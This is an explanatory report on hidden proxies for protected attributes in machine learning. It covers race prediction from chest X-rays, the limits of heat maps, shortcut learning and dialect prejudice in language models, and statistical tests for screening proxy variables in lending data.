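If the information about race comes from outside the organs that matter for diagnosis, removing the rest of the image should make race harder to predict. Sutariya and Petersen tried cropping each X-ray to a rectangle around the lungs, blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them, and evening out the contrast. None of these made much difference to the probe's AUC for race on Boston patients. On Stanford patients, cropping reduced it from 0.62 to 0.59 with little loss of diagnostic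 accuracy. Blacking out reduced it to 0.57, but the diagnostic AUC also fell, from 0.74 to 0.70. Evening out the contrast did not help.

By 2026, researchers had found several signals that contribute to the networks' performance, but no set of nameable features that reproduces it. The brightness counts are the strongest single lead. Even if we take their pooled AUC of 0.77 at face value, it represents about a third of the separation between groups that an AUC of 0.98 requires. Reaching 0.98 would take about eight unrelated signals of that strength.

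### What a heat map can and cannot tell you

A common way to investigate an image model is to make a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. The race studies used a method called Grad-CAM. A late layer of an image network consists of many small grids, each recording how strongly some learned pattern is present in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM calculates how much the output would change if each number in a grid rose slightly, and averages these effects to give the grid a weight. The heat at a location is

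heat = max(0, *w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + …),

where *A*₁ is the strength of the first pattern at that location and *w*₁ is its weight. Suppose there are two patterns with weights of 2 and −1. A location where their strengths are 3 and 1 gets a heat of 5. One where they are 1 and 4 would get −2, which the method replaces with zero. The software then stretches the small grid over the original image.

Heat maps are one kind of feature attribution, a family of methods that score each part of an input by its influence on the output. Another, integrated gradients, starts from a blank image and fades in the real one in small steps. At each step, it multiplies the output's sensitivity to each pixel by the change in that pixel, then adds the result to the pixel's total. These totals add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real image and the blank one.

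Five radiologists examined heat maps from the networks that predicted race and found no region that consistently mattered. The team then covered the highlighted areas and tested the network again. The preprint reports AUCs above 0.86, while the 2022 article reports only that they were at least 0.67. With either figure, the rest of the image still contained information about race.

Even a clearer heat map might not have identified the cue. If it had highlighted the collarbone, the cue could still have been the bone's density, its shape, the sharpness of its edge or the angle of the patient's shoulders. A heat map shows only where a cue is. People have to work out what it is by looking at the image, which they can't do if the cue isn't visible to them.

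Heat maps can still be useful when researchers test the regions they highlight. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024), networks predicted race very accurately from MRI scans of the heart. The heat maps highlighted fat under the skin and image artefacts, which are flaws introduced by the scanning process. Accuracy remained high when the researchers removed the heart from the images, but was low when they cropped the images tightly around the heart. These tests are much stronger evidence than the maps alone that the networks relied on information outside the heart, though they don't establish how the fat or artefacts differ between racial groups.

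Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, tested the harder case, in which the user doesn't know what to look for. They planted artificial cues in training images so they could be sure their models relied on them, then applied several kinds of explanation method, including feature attributions. The methods were ineffective when the user did not know the cue in advance, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Attributions also sometimes indicated that a model relied on a cue when it did not.

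Some of these failures have a mathematical reason. Suppose two models each take one input, the brightness of a single spot, which runs from 0 to 1. Model A's output equals the brightness. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1 as the brightness reaches 0.6, then falls at the same rate as A's rises, so both models output 0.8 at a brightness of 0.8. Any method whose scores must add up to the change in output from a black image will give the spot a score of 0.8 in both cases, even though making the spot slightly brighter would raise A's output and lower B's.

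In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this. Their theorem covers methods, such as integrated gradients, that are complete (the scores add up as above) and linear (the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores). For any reasonably flexible class of models, these methods can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether a small change in an input will raise the output. The theorem doesn't imply that attributions always fail, and it doesn't cover every kind of heat map. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know about the model and then running it on many altered inputs to find out.

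*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method meant to make heat maps useful even when nobody can see the cue. It compares three models: the one being audited, one that predicts the protected attribute, and one trained on balanced data to do the same task as the audited model. OSCAR divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by their average heat for each model. It then removes whatever the balanced model's ranking can explain from the other two rankings, and measures the correlation between what is left. A high correlation means that the audited model depends on the same regions as the attribute model, beyond what the diagnostic task requires.

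In one experiment, the researchers trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs. They chose the 10,000 training X-rays so that all but 50 fitted a pattern linking fluid to the patient's sex. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the type of network and how they divided the images. It fell towards zero as they added more X-rays that broke the pattern. So OSCAR can detect reliance on a cue that nobody can point to, at least when researchers have deliberately built a strong one into the training data.

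OSCAR still requires an auditor to name the attribute and have it recorded for the training images. The images must also be aligned, so that a region shows the same part of the body in each. Because OSCAR works from heat maps, it identifies regions without explaining what is in them, which was also the problem with the collarbone.

### Sex, insurance and beer

Models can also predict a person's sex from photographs of the back of the eye, much as they can predict race from X-rays. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Ryan Poplin and colleagues (2018) trained a network that could tell men from women in these photographs with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors had not known this was possible.

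People have since learned part of that cue. Parsa Delavari and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, studied heat maps from a network that predicts sex and made 14 guesses about how male and female eyes might differ. Nine held up on a separate set of photographs, and five of those held up again on another set. Male eyes had, for example, a longer network of blood vessels and a darker area around the optic nerve. The researchers then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance beforehand and improved markedly. The researchers used heat maps to form their guesses and ordinary measurements to test them. People can therefore uncover a hidden proxy, although nobody has done this for race in chest X-rays.

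Other links are weaker and probably have more to do with people's circumstances. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chi-Yu Chen and colleagues (2025) predicted insurance type from X-rays with no sign of disease, with an AUC of about 0.7. In the United States, insurance type is a rough guide to income.

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained networks on a deliberately implausible task, predicting from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The networks reached AUCs of 0.63 and 0.73 respectively. Knees presumably don't show what people drink, and the researchers traced the result to other variables that can be detected in the images and happen to correlate with diet. A high AUC is therefore not evidence that the imaged body part contains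 a biological sign of the attribute.

### Whether a diagnosis depends on race

Gichoya and colleagues measured whether networks could recover race. They also write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes for different racial groups, but their experiments did not test this, and their evidence of unequal diagnoses came from earlier studies. One of those, by Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, found that chest X-ray models were more likely to miss disease in Black patients. According to Sutariya and Petersen, such gaps tend to disappear once researchers account for differences in age, sex and disease between the groups.

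Unequal errors can also arise when a model ranks patients equally well within each group. A diagnostic model gives each image a score, and the hospital treats scores above a threshold as positive. If one group's scores are all slightly higher, that group gets more false alarms, even though the model still ranks its sick patients above its healthy ones just as well. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 117 chest X-ray models. Within each of two hospitals, none of the models had a statistically significant difference between racial groups in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients. But false-alarm rates differed between racial groups for 107 models at one hospital, typically by 12 per 100 X-rays without the disease, and for 54 models at the other, typically by 6 per 100.

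Higher scores for one group might come from a network using race, or from differences between groups in age, illness or viewing position. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the trained image network with one whose weights were random and trained only a simple classifier on top of it, using X-rays. The unequal errors are therefore less likely to come from a sophisticated race detector that networks acquire in training, though even random weights can pass on some information about race.

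The question is still in dispute. Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues think that diagnostic models may well be using demographic traits as shortcuts, which are rules that work only because of an association in the training data. They also found, in a 2024 study, that making a model fair at one hospital did not reliably make it fair at others.

A probe can't resolve this, because it measures whether a network contains the information it would need for a proxy (proxy capacity), not whether the network uses it (proxy use). In the OSCAR experiment, a probe recovered patients' sex with an AUC of 0.92 from the network trained on the skewed X-rays and 0.91 from the one trained on balanced data, but only the first network showed strong signs of relying on sex. Showing proxy use requires tests that change the information and check whether the diagnosis changes too.

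In a related 2023 study, which Sutariya and Petersen summarize, Ben Glocker and colleagues accounted for other differences between patients and still found small but statistically significant differences between racial groups in the activations of chest X-ray models. The differences were larger in a foundation model, a general-purpose network meant to be adapted to many tasks, than in a model for a single disease. But the diagnostic models carried about as much race information as a network trained only on everyday photographs. The networks in the 2021 preprint were also first trained on photographs, so an AUC of 0.86 does not show that learning to diagnose disease made them rely on race.

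## What changes as models and data grow

Glocker and colleagues' result for the general-purpose X-ray network fits a common worry that proxies get harder to find as models grow and learn from more data. This worry combines three claims: that larger models recover more protected attributes, that their decisions depend more on those attributes, and that people are less able to notice. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model can get better at recovering an attribute without using it in its decisions.

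Most of the evidence comes from language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers measure a network's size by its number of parameters, which are mostly weights. The smallest models discussed here have under 100 million parameters, and the largest have hundreds of billions. Developers usually increase the training data along with the size, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

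### Recovering attributes from text

Even a small model can recover some information about a writer's traits from text. *Hidden Signals in Language* (Agarwalla and Sayer, 2026) used more than a million comments from the discussion site Reddit, whose writers had stated their gender, age, country or personality type. A small ready-made network turned each comment into a list of numbers, and simple classifiers predicted the trait from that list. The classifiers were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. On average, they scored higher than always guessing the more common group by 0.25 for gender, 0.25 for being American and 0.24 for being under 25.

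Those gains are smaller than they sound. If two groups are equally common, always guessing the same one scores 0.33 and tossing a coin scores about 0.5. A gain of 0.25 therefore means a score of about 0.58, only slightly better than a coin toss, so a typical comment reveals little about the person who wrote it. People also state some of this information outright. Personal finance forums were among the most revealing, and people there sometimes mention that they are single men.

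Agarwalla and Sayer suggest that larger language models may be able to infer more, but they didn't test any. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) compared ten freely downloadable models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 525 invented conversations and asked it to guess facts about the writer, such as age or location. The clues are like those in one of the paper's examples, where someone complains about traffic near the Industrial Area, pays 28 for snacks and karak (a spiced tea), and visits the mall before Maghrib, the sunset prayer. The writer is probably a Muslim living in Qatar.

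The larger model guessed better within the Llama 2 and Qwen3 families, but size did not predict performance well across families. Llama-2-13B did substantially worse than several smaller models, and Gemma-4-12B beat the larger Qwen3-14B. Gemma-4-12B also graded the free-text answers, including its own, which may have helped it. Models trained on more text generally did better, but they were also newer and differed in design. The largest model was only twice the size of the smallest, so these results are weak evidence about what happens when models grow a hundredfold.

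The gains are much clearer in identifying who wrote something. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the names and links, then gave a language model with web search a summary of each user's posts. It correctly identified 226 of the 338, and about nine in ten of its guesses were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

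A larger test measured what each step contributed. The system received 987 LinkedIn profiles and had to find the matching accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. It could decline to guess, so the fair comparison is how many people it found at a given level of accuracy.

| Method | People found when 90% of guesses are right | People found when 99% of guesses are right |
|---|---|---|
| Matching lists of attributes, such as city and employer | 0.1% | 0.1% |
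| Matching summaries with a language model | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| The same, plus a little reasoning about the best candidates | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| The same, plus more reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

More data about each person helped too. The researchers also matched Reddit users by their comments about films. With 90% of guesses again right, they found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of comments and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

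Lermen and colleagues did not compare models of different sizes, and people who publicly link their accounts are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide. Identity is also not a protected attribute, although the system looks for demographic clues along the way. Most importantly for hidden proxies, the models used signals that a skilled investigator would recognize. They made the search cheaper, which is bad for privacy, but that doesn't mean the links have become imperceptible.

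### Relying on shortcuts

Researchers test whether larger models rely more on convenient associations by planting a shortcut in the training data and then evaluating the model on data where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted shortcuts in online reviews. In one version, they added "honestly" to none of the one-star reviews, half of the three-star reviews and all of the five-star reviews, then reversed the pattern for testing. A model that had learned to judge the review itself would score the same either way. The F1 score of BERT, a small language model from 2018, fell by 0.31. Llama2-7B's score fell by 0.04 and Llama3-8B's by 0.10, but Llama2-13B's fell by 0.56.

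The shortcuts in these twelve tests included writing style and whether a review named a country or a city. The Llama models were usually misled less than BERT, but Llama2-13B was misled more than Llama2-7B in eight of the tests and about as much in one other. This suggests that size alone doesn't solve the problem, though the result may partly reflect a bad training run, since Llama2-13B also did worse on most of the ordinary Yelp tests.

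The most interesting failure came when Zhou and colleagues asked models to rate how a beer felt in the mouth, based on reviews. They paired each review with a comment about the beer's smell that had the same rating. When they broke that link, Llama2-7B's score fell by 0.03 and the newer Llama3-8B's fell by 0.23. They suggest that a model that is better at picking up subtle features may also be more susceptible to subtle shortcuts. This is what someone worried about hidden proxies would expect, but Llama3-8B resisted several other shortcuts well, so the pattern is far from general.

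Other researchers have studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from a few worked examples in the prompt, without further training. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveyed this work and concluded that larger models were often more prone to shortcuts. This may be because larger models learn more from the examples, including their misleading patterns. If so, the effect of size may depend on whether the shortcut is in the training data or the prompt.

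A surname is a more familiar kind of proxy. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people and linked their surnames to facts such as where they were born or worked, varying the strength of the link. They trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters to answer questions about people in the training data and to say "I don't know" about anyone else. As the link got stronger, the models recalled fewer facts correctly and said "I don't know" less often when asked about people outside the training data. The larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

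Shortcuts also persist in models that take both images and text. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested fifteen such models on 124 misleading patterns and found that even the best often relied on these patterns. These studies show that larger models still use shortcuts, but not that they consistently rely on them more than smaller models do.

### When better data make a proxy less useful

A larger model with better data might also rely less on proxies. Prince and Schwarcz predicted this for attributes that are useful only because the true cause is missing from the data, and we can roughly estimate how large the effect might be.

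Suppose men's car-insurance claims average $100 a year more than women's, entirely because men drive differently. The insurer has an imperfect measure of driving. The measure's reliability, *r*, is the share of its variation within each sex that reflects real differences in driving. If the insurer also knew each driver's sex, the best prediction would put a weight of *r* on the measure and 1 − *r* on the average for that sex.

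Now remove sex from the data, so that the model has to estimate it from other inputs. Let *s* be the average probability of being male that those estimates give to men, minus the average they give to women. It is 0 if the inputs reveal nothing about sex and 1 if they reveal it completely. If driving follows a bell curve within each sex, and the other inputs are related to driving only through sex, the average difference between predictions for men and women is

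$100 × *r* + $100 × (1 − *r*) × *s*.

The first term comes from measured driving and the second from the proxy.

| | *r* | *s* | Difference from measured driving | Difference from the proxy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, basic driving data | 0.5 | 0.5 | $50 | $25 | $75 |
| Large model, basic driving data | 0.5 | 0.9 | $50 | $45 | $95 |
| Large model, good driving data | 0.9 | 0.9 | $90 | $9 | $99 |

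The large model infers sex equally well with basic and good driving data. The proxy accounts for almost half of the difference in predictions between men and women with basic data, but less than a tenth with good data. The total difference barely changes, so an auditor who looked only at average prices for men and women would miss the improvement.

This escape is not available when the forbidden attribute is itself the cause, as with Huntington's disease.

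### What the dialect study found

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that scale makes the problem of hidden proxies worse. It tested whether language models judge people differently for writing in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. The texts never mention race, so dialect serves as a proxy for it.

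The method comes from linguistics, where researchers play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. For example, "they be feelin too real", from a tweet about bad dreams, becomes "they feel too real". They put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says [the tweet] tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to each of 37 adjectives as the next word. They also ran the tests on 2,000 tweets in each dialect that were not translations of each other. This comparison is less controlled but more realistic, because people who write in different dialects often write about different things.

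For a matched set of *n* pairs, the score for an adjective *x* is

*q*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ log [*p*(*x* | African American English) / *p*(*x* | Standard American English)].

If a model gave "lazy" a probability of 2% after every tweet in African American English and 1% after every translation, the word's score would be log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means dialect makes no difference.

The study covered twelve models: four sizes of GPT2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one version each of GPT3.5 and GPT4. The adjectives they linked most strongly to African American English included "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". These were closer to the stereotypes about African Americans that Americans reported in a 1933 survey than to those reported in later surveys. When the prompts described someone as Black, the adjectives were much more positive. GPT4's top five were then "passionate",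 "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant", compared with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant" when the only cue was dialect.

The researchers then tested decisions about jobs by measuring how strongly the models linked each dialect to 84 occupations. The occupations most strongly linked to African American English included cook, soldier and guard, and the least strongly linked included psychologist, professor and economist. Overall, the models linked African American English to less prestigious occupations. This relationship was statistically significant for GPT2, RoBERTa and T5 but not for GPT3.5, and the researchers could not test it on GPT4.

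The criminal justice experiment used invented trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over a life sentence 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. GPT4 alone chose death 10.5% and 6.2% of the time, respectively. T5 showed almost no difference in sentencing.

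The tweets had nothing to do with any crime, and the models had to choose between two words, so these percentages don't predict what would happen in a real court. But they are good evidence of proxy use, because the matched pairs changed the dialect while keeping the meaning the same. The researchers also tested whether a general bias against dialects or against any departure from standard English could explain the results, and found that neither adequately did.

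To compare models of different sizes, Hofmann and colleagues calculated the average score of the adjectives in the 1933 stereotype minus the average score of the rest. They used dialect to measure covert prejudice and open mentions of race to measure overt prejudice. A covert score of 0.187 means that switching to African American English typically raised the probability of stereotypical adjectives by about 21% relative to the others.

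| Model, from smallest version to largest | Covert prejudice | Overt prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 0.087, 0.090, 0.105, 0.089 | 0.044, −0.040, −0.006, 0.041 |
| RoBERTa | 0.118, 0.166 | −0.058, −0.090 |
| T5 | 0.005, 0.074, 0.073, 0.113 | 0.088, −0.002, −0.011, −0.091 |
| GPT3 | 0.153 | 0.135 |
| GPT3.5 | 0.187 | −0.119 |

The study concludes that larger models have more covert prejudice and less overt prejudice. The increase in covert prejudice is visible in T5 and RoBERTa but nearly absent in GPT2. At the largest size, the conclusion depends on GPT3.5 alone, because the size comparison left out GPT4. GPT3.5 also differs from the smaller models in its training, since OpenAI had trained it on human feedback (people's ratings of its answers).

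GPT3 helps separate the effect of size from that of human feedback, although Hofmann and colleagues used it only to study feedback. It is the predecessor of GPT3.5 and about as large, but was not trained with human feedback. Its overt prejudice score was 0.135, higher than that of any smaller model, so the low overt score of GPT3.5 is probably due to human feedback and not to size. The rise in covert prejudice with size is better supported, since GPT3 scored 0.153, more than every smaller model except the larger RoBERTa. Human feedback had no statistically significant effect on covert prejudice.

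All twelve models are now several generations old. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4, with the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, and again gave worse ratings to the tweets in African American English. The gaps were mostly small to moderate when the models rated each tweet separately, and generally grew when the models saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, they grew by 52% on average. The effect was less consistent in Llama models other than LLaMA-3.1-8B. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants may therefore get more bias than a test of one application at a time would suggest.

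Kondapally and colleagues also found that telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often widened the side-by-side gaps. They say this contradicts Hofmann and colleagues' finding that overt prejudice is milder, but the two studies measured different things. Hofmann and colleagues asked about Black people without showing any text, while Kondapally and colleagues labelled tweets already written in the dialect. A model could easily give flattering answers about a group in general and still mark down a text labelled as the group's dialect. The new study doesn't establish a trend with model size, since its three main models come from three different developers.

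### Whether people can tell

No published study appears to have measured how well people can find a model's proxies as the model gets larger, so this part of the claim is an inference. The related evidence is mixed.

The dialect results support it in one respect. An auditor who asked GPT3.5 or GPT4 about Black people would have seen only compliments, while GPT2's answers to the same questions would have raised suspicion. But the proxy itself was never hard to perceive, because anyone can see that two tweets are in different dialects. Comparing matched texts revealed the prejudice in GPT4 as well as in GPT2. The newer models' complimentary answers to direct questions are probably due more to training on human feedback than to size.

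The closest test with people is *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). The study covered nine image networks with 7 to 89 million parameters, trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. Each network contains many units, which respond strongly to some images and weakly to others. Participants saw examples of strong and weak images for one unit, then had to say which of two new images would produce the stronger response. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers.

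When shown real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither larger networks nor larger datasets made the units easier to understand. Some of the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the study, but there was little overall change. The participants were not looking for proxies, however, and the networks were far smaller than current models. Larger networks also usually have more units, so auditing them could take more work even if each unit were equally clear.

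The main evidence against the claim comes from models' explanations of their own decisions. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tested 75 language models by altering an input and checking whether the explanation mentioned the alteration when it had affected the decision. Larger and more capable models did better on every measure. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input in a way that would change their own decision. Larger models succeeded more often, and their edits agreed more closely with the reasons people gave.

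The improvement may not continue indefinitely. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations helped a second model predict what the first would do. The explanations became steadily more helpful across six sizes of Qwen 3, but commercial models showed no clear trend. The paper suggests that size stops mattering much once a model is moderately capable.

Explanations are also most useful when people can name the cue. An explanation can include an applicant's surname, but nobody has yet described what reveals race in a chest X-ray, so it is unclear what an accurate explanation of a diagnosis that depended on race would contain.

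Automatic checks have trouble for a different reason. Wang and colleagues tried several methods of detecting when a language model had made up an answer, including probes on its activations. The methods worked less well as the link between surname and fact got stronger. In similar tests on two existing models of 20 and 30 billion parameters, most methods did barely better than chance on questions whose subject and answer were most closely associated in Wikipedia. These methods look for false answers, not proxies, but many depend on signs of uncertainty. A model that has learned a strong association gives the same answer confidently each time, so there may be little uncertainty to detect.

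## Screening the inputs for proxies

An auditor can look for proxies before a model is trained by checking each input against a list of protected attributes. American lenders have run such checks for decades because regulators examine them for discrimination. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people involved in this work and found that lenders' methods vary widely. Sharma, who draws on those interviews, reports that lenders often combine a reviewer's judgement with a search for variables that correlate strongly with a protected attribute, then sort the variables into green, yellow and red lists. Regulators have not told lenders what should separate one list from the next.

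### What an average misses

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no such relationship. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, whatever the shape of the relationship. For an input *X* and group membership *Z*, it is

*I*(*X*; *Z*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *z*) ln [*p*(*x*, *z*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*z*))],

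where *p*(*x*, *z*) is the share of people with a particular combination of values, and the sum runs over all combinations. If the input and the group are unrelated, *p*(*x*, *z*) always equals *p*(*x*) *p*(*z*), so every logarithm is zero.

Weerts and colleagues calculated mutual information for the Adult census data. The relationship column, which contains "husband" and "wife", scored 0.271 for sex, and native country scored 0.094 for race. Their counts imply that no column could score above about 0.64 for sex in this dataset, so the relationship column removes about 43% of the uncertainty about a person's sex. Weerts and colleagues, however, give the maximum as 1 and point out that neither score is close to it. Raw scores are easy to misread in this way. Weerts and colleagues recommend also looking at a table of counts, which makes the pattern for husbands and wives obvious.

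Both measures average over the whole population, so they can miss a value that reveals membership for only a few people. Sharma simulated 10,000 people, a fifth of whom belonged to a group. About 100 people had a rare value of one input, and about 96 of them were members. Yet the value's correlation with membership was only 0.19, and the mutual information was 0.014 out of a possible 0.50. The AUC was 0.51, because the value doesn't help rank the other 9,900 people.

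Correlation also fails when members cluster in the middle of an input's range, as parents of young children do in the range of ages. In a simulation of this pattern, one tenth of the population fell in a band where about 96% of people were members. The correlation was only 0.02 because membership did not rise or fall steadily along the range. Mutual information was better at detecting the link, at 0.147.

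The Adult data has the same problem with rare values. Of the 122 people whose native country is China, 119 are in the category for Asians and Pacific Islanders, but the value "China" has a mutual information of only 0.008 with that category. The value "United States" scores 0.035, although only 1% of the people who have it are in the category. It scores higher because it applies to 43,832 people, who are each a little less likely than average to be in the category.

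### Looking for the most revealing value

Sharma's alternative, the distributional proxy test, looks for the most revealing part of an input instead of an average. The auditor first divides the input into regions. For a category such as occupation, each value is a region. For a number such as income, the auditor might cut the range into ten regions with equal numbers of people. The auditor then works out what share of the people in each region belong to the group, takes the highest share, and calls the input a proxy if that share is at least

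*T* = *Bπ* / (1 − *π* + *Bπ*).

Here *π* is the group's share of the population. *B*, the Bayes factor, is the strength of evidence the auditor requires, expressed as how many times more common a region must be among members than among non-members.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The odds of group membership within a region equal the odds in the population multiplied by *B*. If the group is half the population, the odds start at 1 to 1, and a *B* of 19 raises them to 19 to 1, a share of 0.95. If the group is 3% of the population, the same *B* raises the odds from 3 to 97 to 57 to 97, a share of about 0.37. If the auditor instead used a threshold of 95% for every group, then for a small group an input would have to provide far stronger evidence of membership to count as a proxy.

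| Group's share of the population | Threshold *T* when *B* is 19 | *B* needed to reach a fixed threshold of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.99 | 4.75 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 19 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 76 |
| 3% | 0.37 | 614 |

With *B* set to 19, the test flagged the obvious proxies for sex in the Adult data, "husband" and "wife". It also flagged work in private households as a proxy for being a woman. Only 242 people have this occupation, but 94% of them are women. About 1.4% of the women in the data do this work, compared with 0.04% of the men, so the Bayes factor is about 33. An auditor who relied on mutual information (0.004) or AUC (0.50) would have had no reason to examine this occupation.

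The test can count a value as a proxy for a group even when most people with that value are outside the group. The race category "other" covers 0.8% of the Adult data, so its threshold is about 0.14. The test therefore counts the Dominican Republic as a proxy for this category, although only 20% of the 103 people from there are in it. For White people the threshold is 0.99, and no value reaches it.

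The results also depend on the size of the regions. A single region containing everyone would give the group's overall share, while with one region per person, the highest share would always be 1. Smaller regions make it possible to find smaller pockets of members but also produce more false alarms. To limit false alarms, Sharma used a cautious estimate of each share, near the bottom of its plausible range, and left out values with fewer than 30 records. This excluded Laos, although all 23 people from there are in the category for Asians and Pacific Islanders. Weerts and colleagues had noticed the same 23 records and also thought them too few to rely on.

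Choosing *B* is a policy decision. Sharma suggests calculating the Bayes factors of inputs that lenders already consider acceptable, such as credit scores, and using them as reference points. That would make a lender's decisions more consistent, but it assumes that current practice is about right.

### Altering an input instead of dropping it

A lender could alter a proxy instead of dropping it and losing accuracy. A second model, which Sharma calls an adjuster, takes an applicant's other inputs and calculates a correction, which the lender adds to the proxy's value. The lender trains the adjuster to lower the highest group share in any region, with a penalty for large corrections. The lender needs people's group labels to train the adjuster but not to use it. Upstart funded this research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

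In simulations, every input that had failed the test passed it after adjustment. When the input strongly predicted the target, the adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that the lender would have lost by dropping it. For weak predictors, the figure ranged from 39% to 137%, probably because there was so little accuracy to lose that the results were mostly due to chance.

Sharma also tried the adjuster on 2018 survey data from California, with a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. Education was a proxy for the racial category "some other race", which covers 11.7% of people in the data but about 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Education narrowly failed the test with *B* set to 3, but would easily have passed with *B* set to 19, where the threshold would have been 0.72.

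| Version of the education column | Highest group share in any region | AUC gained compared with dropping the column |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.29 | 0.0102 |
| Light adjustment | 0.24 | 0.0091 |
| Medium adjustment | 0.16 | 0.0079 |
| Heavy adjustment | 0.14 | 0.0052 |
| Random noise added | 0.15 | −0.0004 |

The medium adjustment kept about three quarters of the benefit of including education. Random noise that hid the group about as well eliminated the benefit. Even the full benefit was small, since dropping the column reduced the model's AUC only from 0.896 to 0.887.

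The adjustment hides less than these figures suggest. Suppose an applicant has a credit history of 20 years, and the adjuster calculates a correction of −6 from her other inputs. The lender's model receives the adjusted value, 14, along with those other inputs. A flexible enough model could learn to calculate the −6 itself and recover the original 20. The adjusted column reveals less on its own, but the inputs together reveal as much as before. Sharma acknowledges that the method handles only simple proxies.

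### Testing combinations

Checking combinations of inputs directly soon becomes impractical. A thousand inputs form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. If each test takes a thousandth of a second, testing all the triples takes about two days, all sets of four more than a year, and all sets of five about 260 years. Testing small sets may not be enough anyway, because each of the twenty weak cues in the earlier calculation has a Bayes factor of only 1.5, and it would take eight of them to exceed 19.

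False alarms become a problem long before computing time does. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, testing every triple will produce about 1.7 million of them. Weerts and colleagues point out that the number of tests grows further if the auditor considers several protected attributes and subgroups of people. They suggest search methods that avoid testing every combination, such as beam search, which keeps the most promising small combinations at each step and extends only those. But beam search could easily miss a combination like the one in the earlier coin-toss example, where neither input looked promising on its own.

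An easier approach is to train one classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the inputs at once. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model as the one under audit, so that the classifier can find any kind of relationship the model could. Ceccon and colleagues trained such classifiers for their seven datasets. The AUC was 0.93 for sex in the Adult data, 0.69 for race in the COMPAS criminal-justice records, and 0.998 for sex in a set of chest X-rays.

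These scores were a useful warning of harm. Ceccon and colleagues ran eight tests, one for each dataset and a second on Adult for marital status. In the most extreme version of their label-bias experiment, they changed all the disadvantaged group's good outcomes to bad ones. They measured how often the model correctly recognized people with good outcomes in each group. In the four tests where the classifier's AUC was above 0.9, the gap between the groups widened by 27 to 47 percentage points. In the other four, it shrank slightly in one and widened by at most 19 points in the rest.

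A classifier like this does not identify the proxy. With a table, the auditor can at least check which columns contributed most, but with an image the same check would produce a list of pixels. Location data pose a similar problem. Weerts and colleagues note that some advertising technology can locate people to the nearest metre, which is enough to tell whether someone is in the men's or the women's bathroom. Neither latitude nor longitude alone is a proxy for sex, so an auditor would need a map of the building to find the link.

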